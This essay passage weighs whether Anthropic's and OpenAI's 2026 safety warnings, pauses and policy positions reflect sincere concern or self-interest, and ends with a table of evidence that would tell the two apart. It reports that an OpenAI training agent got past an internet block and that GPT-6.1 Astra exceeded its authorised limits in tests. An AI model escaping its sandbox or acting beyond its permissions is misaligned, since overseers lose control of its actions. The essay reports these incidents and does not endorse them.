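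Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the marketing charge against an earlier essay by Amodei because he took opposing arguments seriously and admitted he could be wrong, but a skilled advocate would do that too. The State of AI makes a stronger argument about warnings from Anthropic's staff in the same month. One researcher quit and warned about extinction, and the head of alignment research, who works on keeping AI under human control, said there was no plan. The newsletter argues that no bank selling the company's shares would want such headlines. This suggests that the staff were sincere, but the argument applies less well to Amodei's later essay, which was far more polished and offered a plan.

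Anthropic's dispute with the American government may be the best evidence of its sincerity. Nolan recounts that the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about sales would probably have given way. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose business over some principles, but it was about how customers use AI, not how fast the company develops it.

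Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This could be a costly signal, because a company that breaks its own safety rules has more to lose from letting outsiders watch than one that follows them. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On the day the shares began trading, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He did not make this conditional on rivals doing the same. No public case has yet tested this promise when Anthropic had a finished model and rivals were ready to match it.

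Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. That weakens these practices as evidence of belief, because a company that cared only about hiring good engineers would adopt some of them too.

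Publishing the essay required little sacrifice, so the essay alone is weak evidence of belief. Amodei's long record suggests that he probably does believe in the danger, but there is little evidence so far that Anthropic will fall behind its rivals because of that belief.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI delayed its own work several times in 2026, which was a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet block and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause on other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported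 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI gave up sales by withholding the model just after Anthropic released a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI also had less need than Anthropic to impress stock-market investors, since it was planning to delay its own IPO until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. Still, the next day Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

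News that a model is too dangerous to sell can impress investors. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking this effect in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse. OpenAI released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI may also have had more ordinary reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its permissions is a defective product, and customers might sue over any damage it causes. Even a company unconcerned about catastrophes would probably hold it back, especially with regulators and a senator already investigating. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed its test results, but weak evidence that it feared losing control of AI altogether.

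The September pause may also have been narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents still rose sharply in October. Either the pause did not cover most of the agents they used, or it ended quickly.

### Facts that would separate the readings

| Fact to look for | More likely if the concern is sincere | More likely if it is mainly self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators' reports on Anthropic | Evaluators publish bad findings without needing approval | Anthropic can edit or delay the findings |
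| A finished Anthropic model that evaluators doubt | Anthropic holds it back while rivals sell theirs | Anthropic releases it on schedule |
| Anthropic's lobbying | It spends money on binding limits that would slow its own models | It backs only rules that mainly burden smaller rivals |
| Terms of OpenAI's pause | OpenAI publishes which models it stopped, for how long and why it restarted | OpenAI never gives details |
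| GPT-6.1 Astra inside OpenAI | OpenAI restricts its own researchers' use too | Researchers keep using it to build the next model |
| Private messages from before the announcements | Executives discuss the same dangers in private | Executives mostly discuss investors and regulators |

The private messages would be the strongest evidence because the people who wrote them weren't addressing the public. Outsiders may eventually see some of them. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The agency can demand internal documents.
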